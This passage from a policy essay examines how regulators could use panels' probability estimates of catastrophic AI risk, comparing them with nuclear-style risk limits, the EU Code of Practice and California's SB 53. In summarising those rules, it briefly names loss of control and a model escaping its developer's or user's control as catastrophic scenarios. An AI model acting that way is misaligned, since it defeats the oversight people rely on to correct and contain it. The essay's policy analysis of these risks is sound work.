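If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and extra testing would remove a tenth of the risk, tests costing $20 million are worthwhile above a probability of 0.02%. A panel split between 0.005% and 0.04% would disagree about them. If the tests cost $2 million, the threshold falls to 0.002% and both groups should support them. A disputed estimate can therefore justify more tests or a duty to notify the regulator, but it is a poor basis for keeping a model off the market.

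The second use is to check a developer's figure. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators who enforce a limit on estimated risk may have to make their own estimates, since companies have a reason to produce low ones. A panel's figure can serve as a check even if it is wrong, provided that it covers the same event, period and safeguards as the developer's and that the panellists did more than repeat what the developer told them. If the developer estimates 1 in 100,000 and the panel estimates 1 in 2,000, the regulator can ask which step in the reasoning explains the fiftyfold difference.

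The main difficulty is that the developer may have no estimate to check. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. A regulator may first have to make the developer put numbers on its verbal descriptions of risk. The regulator should compare reasons as well as figures, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

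A starting value can be even rougher, because later evidence will correct it. Suppose the panel estimates a 2% chance that a model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A trial would detect this ability 80% of the time if the model has it and give a false alarm 10% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 8, which raises the estimate to 14%, while a negative result multiplies the odds by 0.22, which lowers the estimate to 0.45%.

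An eightfold change is as large as the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates in 2022, so a good trial could matter more than the choice of panel on this kind of question. No test provides nearly as strong evidence about extinction, so this approach suits narrow questions about abilities and safeguards. The regulator also needs a list of the evidence the panellists had already seen, because if they knew about the trial when they gave their 2%, she would be counting it twice.

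Anyone who publishes a number as a record of opinion needs only to report accurately whom they asked, when, in what words, and the range of answers. The 2022 tournament and LEAP already mostly meet this standard. Such a record can still be useful, for example to a parliamentary committee that wants to know whether a witness's view is unusual.

### A worked comparison with a limit

The tournament's median probabilities of extinction from AI were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, these come to about 0.005% a year (1 in 20,000) and 0.04% a year (1 in 2,600). Under a hypothetical legal limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the superforecasters' figure would be about half the limit and the experts' about four times the limit, so compliance would depend on which group's estimate the regulator used.

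This limit is only an illustration, borrowed from nuclear power, where the US regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year. Core damage is much milder than extinction. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed much of a core without any confirmed deaths, whereas a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction means about 800,000 expected deaths a year.

A limit on the risk to each individual is a closer match, since extinction would kill everyone. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set this limit at one in a million a year. The superforecasters' figure is about 50 times that and the experts' about 400 times, so either figure would exceed the limit. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, as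 in many industries, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The superforecasters' figure would fall in this middle range and the experts' in the unacceptable one.

Limits on the risk of large accidents vary much more than panels' estimates do. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit on transporting dangerous substances makes a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The estimates of the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight. A regulator should therefore give at least as much thought to the limit as to the panel.

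She also has to decide what the limit covers. The tournament's forecasts covered all the AI people might build this century, while the nuclear benchmark applies to each reactor separately. The world has roughly 400 power reactors, so if each just met the benchmark, there would be about a 4% chance each year of core damage somewhere. If twenty AI models shared the experts' 0.04% equally, each would account for 0.002% and fall below the limit. Equal shares are arbitrary, but they show that a forecast can exceed a limit on all AI even if each model meets that limit individually.

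American rules for rocket launches once had this problem on a smaller scale. They set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. The regulator later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged. A regulator who wants one overall limit on AI risk would have to set limits for individual models or dangers that add up to it.

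Another problem with spreading the probability evenly over 78 years is that it leaves out the tournament's forecasts for 2030 and 2050, which can be used to calculate a separate rate for each period.

| Period | Superforecasters, yearly chance of extinction from AI | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

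Both groups' estimates for the period up to 2030 are well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. A regulator deciding in 2022 about a model that would be obsolete by 2030 would have found no conflict between them. A figure like 1 in 8 million deserves little trust, but a legal limit should at least apply to the years in which the decision has effect.

### What current rules ask for

Two of the main sets of rules for frontier developers are the EU's code for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. Neither requires a numerical probability or a forecasting panel.

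The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk" and names four dangers that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each one, the developer must "estimate the probability and severity of harm", in either words or numbers. The code's examples of a valid estimate include a score of "moderate", a probability of "unlikely" paired with an impact of "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

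The developer then compares the risk with tiers it defined in advance. These tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include risk estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company decides how much risk is acceptable but cannot change that level just before a release. Companies must also leave a safety margin that accounts for possible errors and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, so a developer that relies on forecasts should leave a wide margin.

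Panels have a small role in the code, which lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information that isn't about a particular model. Developers must also estimate when they will reach their next risk tier, and they can use surveys and combined forecasts to do so. A panel could therefore contribute to a developer's assessment, but the developer would choose the panel.

A panel couldn't replace the outside testing that the code requires. Independent evaluators must normally test a model before release, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must know the danger in question and have experience of testing models, which rules out most superforecasters. They also need enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 working days for most tests. The code's definition of independence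 covers money, management and control over conclusions, as it would for an auditor.

The code could nevertheless give a panel better material. Before release, developers send the EU's AI Office a report with their risk estimates, all the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. The public gets at most a summary. A panel convened by the AI Office could read far more than one convened by a university, provided the Office found a lawful way to share confidential documents. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs urge the Office to set up a foresight unit and complain that nobody currently has the job of following developments at the frontier. Such a unit could run a standing panel.

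California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

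The law does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds and use outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers can meet these requirements without giving a percentage.

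A panel's estimate of the chance of extinction or of 800 million deaths would not help much in applying this law, because the law covers much smaller disasters. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage comes closer, but its financial threshold is 100 times the law's and, unlike the law, it doesn't restrict how the harm comes about. A Californian official who wanted a useful number would have to ask forecasters a question that uses the law's definition.

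The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer called a risk negligible after a well-run panel had put it at 5%, the panel's report might help an official argue that the statement was unreasonable. The report would not prove the statement false, since the developer could reply that its own staff knew the model better.

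### Using the panel to set a capability threshold

A panel could also be given legal effect less directly, through capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They would also let companies consider risk estimates directly, but only as one consideration among several until the estimates become more reliable. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk society should accept.

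The forecasts that accompanied the laboratory trial of AI help for beginners show how this could work. The panel put the yearly risk of a major disease outbreak at 0.7% if a quarter of beginners with AI succeeded and 1.3% if half did. Suppose the law allows AI to raise that risk by half a percentage point, from 0.3% to 0.8%. Between the two forecasts, the estimate reaches 0.8% when about

25% + (0.8 − 0.7) / (1.3 − 0.7) × 25% ≈ 29%

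of beginners succeed. The regulator might set the capability threshold at 20% to leave a margin for error. A developer would then have to run a trial and show that fewer than 20% of beginners succeed with its model.

With this method, any dispute over a particular model would be about a measurable result, and the panel would not have to meet again for each release. The panel's mistakes would still affect the threshold. Some of the rise in the forecasts may also reflect panellists' other assumptions about a world with such capable AI, so the regulator should have them repeat the exercise every year or so.

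Other specialists broadly share this caution. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for the OECD. Of the 379 specialists invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
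| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, its developer should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Expert opinion should be a basis for setting risk thresholds | 0.63 |
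| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants were exactly neutral, on average, about a strict rule such as a ban on deploying any system over a risk threshold. They strongly agreed that crossing a threshold should lead to further scrutiny. This supports attaching mild duties to uncertain estimates and reserving bans for cases with better evidence.

The statement about expert opinion concerns how much risk to accept, so it should not be read as support for forecasting panels. That is a question of values, on which superforecasters have no special authority. Participants would rather have panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people set the thresholds (1.08). A regulator should have one group estimate the risk and another decide what is tolerable.

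The survey is a limited guide. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and fewer than 120 people answered the later questions, including the one about a strict rule. Schuett is also one of Koessler's co-authors. Their central proposal is to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Participants from the private sector, which would have to carry out the proposal, were neutral (−0.08), while the others mildly agreed (0.70).

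### Comparing developers and years

If one panel gives developer A's model a 0.1% risk and another gives developer B's model 0.3%, a regulator can't tell whether B's model is really more dangerous unless both panels answered the same question. The panels should consider the same event over the same period and make the same assumptions about the world, including whether rival models are already on sale. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit companies' yearly planning, though a plot to build a biological weapon might take longer.

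The panels should also share members. Suppose the median rises from 0.1% to 0.2% between one year and the next. With an entirely new panel, the rise could come from the people and not from the models. If the same n people answer both times, and their answers in the two years have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average change is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

where σ is the spread of individual answers, best measured on a logarithmic scale. With new people, ρ is zero. If it is 0.9 for returning panellists, which is plausible given how rarely forecasters changed their minds in 2022, twenty of them measure the change as precisely as 200 new recruits would each year. The regulator could keep half the panel each year and replace the rest. She would use everyone's answers for the level of risk and the returning members' answers for the trend.

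Each panel could also rate an older model that earlier panels have rated. If a new panel estimates twice the risk for that model that earlier panels did, its members are probably more worried in general, and the regulator can allow for that when reading their other estimates.

Panellists should receive one information pack per model, with the same headings and the same tests for every developer. Otherwise, a frank developer that describes twelve ways its model could cause harm may get a higher estimate than one that describes only two, even if the models are equally dangerous. The pack should mark each gap so that panellists can see when a developer has declined to supply a result. The reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office would be a good basis for the pack.

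If the regulator publishes every forecast, readers can compare how many panellists put each model's risk above the limit. The regulator can also use this count as a trigger. For example, a duty could apply when more than half the panel puts the risk above the limit, or more than a quarter if the duty is easy to meet.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear regulators have used expert probabilities for decades, though their first attempt went badly. They had argued for years that physical barriers would contain any reactor accident, but in 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through them. Regulators then needed probability estimates to argue that such an accident was possible but very unlikely.

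The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, but kept using the method.

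Later accidents suggest that WASH-1400's estimate was optimistic. Those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted or destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is loose because WASH-1400 studied two American designs, but nobody will ever be able to make even a loose check of this kind on a forecast of human extinction.

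The commission's next big study was NUREG-1150, the five-plant assessment of 1990. Critics of the 1987 draft had objected to its informal use of expert judgement, so the team adopted a stricter procedure. Specialists had training in probability, took time to study each problem, and discussed it before giving separate estimates with written reasons. A typical question was how much pressure a particular containment building could withstand. To answer it, they could study the plant's design, computer simulations of accidents and the results of physical experiments.

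In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute both estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and their results differed widely. The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry set up a committee to find out why. The committee concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. Under its 1997 guidelines, experts are to evaluate all the credible views, including those they disagree with, and describe the range of opinion that the informed scientific community would hold. Experts work from the same data, such as earthquake catalogues and geological maps, and in the most thorough studies reviewers follow the work from the beginning.

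AI panels could copy most of this procedure, but few could get the same access to technical details. The nuclear experts judged parts of a machine with its drawings in front of them, and analysts then combined their answers. The closest AI equivalent is a panel that estimates how often a particular safeguard will fail, using the developer's test records. The nuclear precedent gives good support to that kind of panel. It gives hardly any support to using superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100 in a licensing decision, because producing those estimates is a very different exercise.

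People in the industry also questioned the comparison at a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the AI Action Summit. They pointed out that AI changes constantly, has many uses and has little history of accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair argument for starting early, but a slow study is much less useful for an AI model than for a reactor that runs for decades.

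Nuclear regulators were also slow to rely on their numbers. The commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, eleven years after WASH-1400. According to Koessler and colleagues, it uses them to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements. So even in the nuclear industry, where the limit of 1 in 10,000 came from, exceeding it does not automatically trigger regulatory action.

### Objections to using the numbers

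Some critics worry about false precision. A figure of 0.38% looks like a measurement, and officials may forget that it is the median of widely varying guesses. Participants at the summit meeting added that numbers can hide value judgements about how much safety is enough. Both dangers are real, but a rating of "low risk" hides the same judgements and also leaves readers to guess the probability.

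The better remedy is to publish numbers with ranges wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. The Lewis group criticized WASH-1400 for ranges that were too narrow, but still wanted regulators to keep calculating risks. An AI regulator could base legal duties on broad risk bands, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, with heavier duties in each higher band. Two similar models could still fall on either side of a boundary, as with any limit, but their duties would differ less than under a single threshold.

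A second objection is that the choice of panellists can determine the panel's estimate, even when the regulator has no bad intentions. Suppose a pool of qualified people is evenly divided between sceptics, who put a risk at 0.12%, and worried people, who put it at 20%. If the regulator draws twenty names at random, at least 13 will come from one side about a quarter of the time. The average estimate is 7% with 13 sceptics and 13% with 13 worried panellists. A dishonest regulator could keep drawing until she got the panel she wanted.

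Before she draws names from a published list, she should let developers and their critics challenge the names on it. She should then draw only once, in public. If she can afford it, she should draw two panels from the same list and have them work separately. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit, the number is too unstable to trigger any serious action.

A developer that loses months of sales could also sue, arguing that the panel's number is mere opinion, that its members were biased, or that they never saw the model. American courts generally expect an agency to explain its decision and answer serious objections, so a decision supported only by the panel's median would be easy to challenge.

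A 1980 Supreme Court case suggests how judges might treat the probability. The court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The lead opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The agency did not have to calculate the risk exactly, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them. The decision interpreted one particular statute, but it gives some reason to hope that a court would accept a well-documented expert estimate as part of the evidence.

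The regulator's position would be weakest if the law made the panel's figure the only ground for a decision. She would do better to rely on test results and incident reports too, and to publish the panellists' reasons. She should also let the developer correct factual errors and submit evidence before the panel gives its final estimates. A developer that declined would find it harder to argue in court that the panel knew too little about its model.
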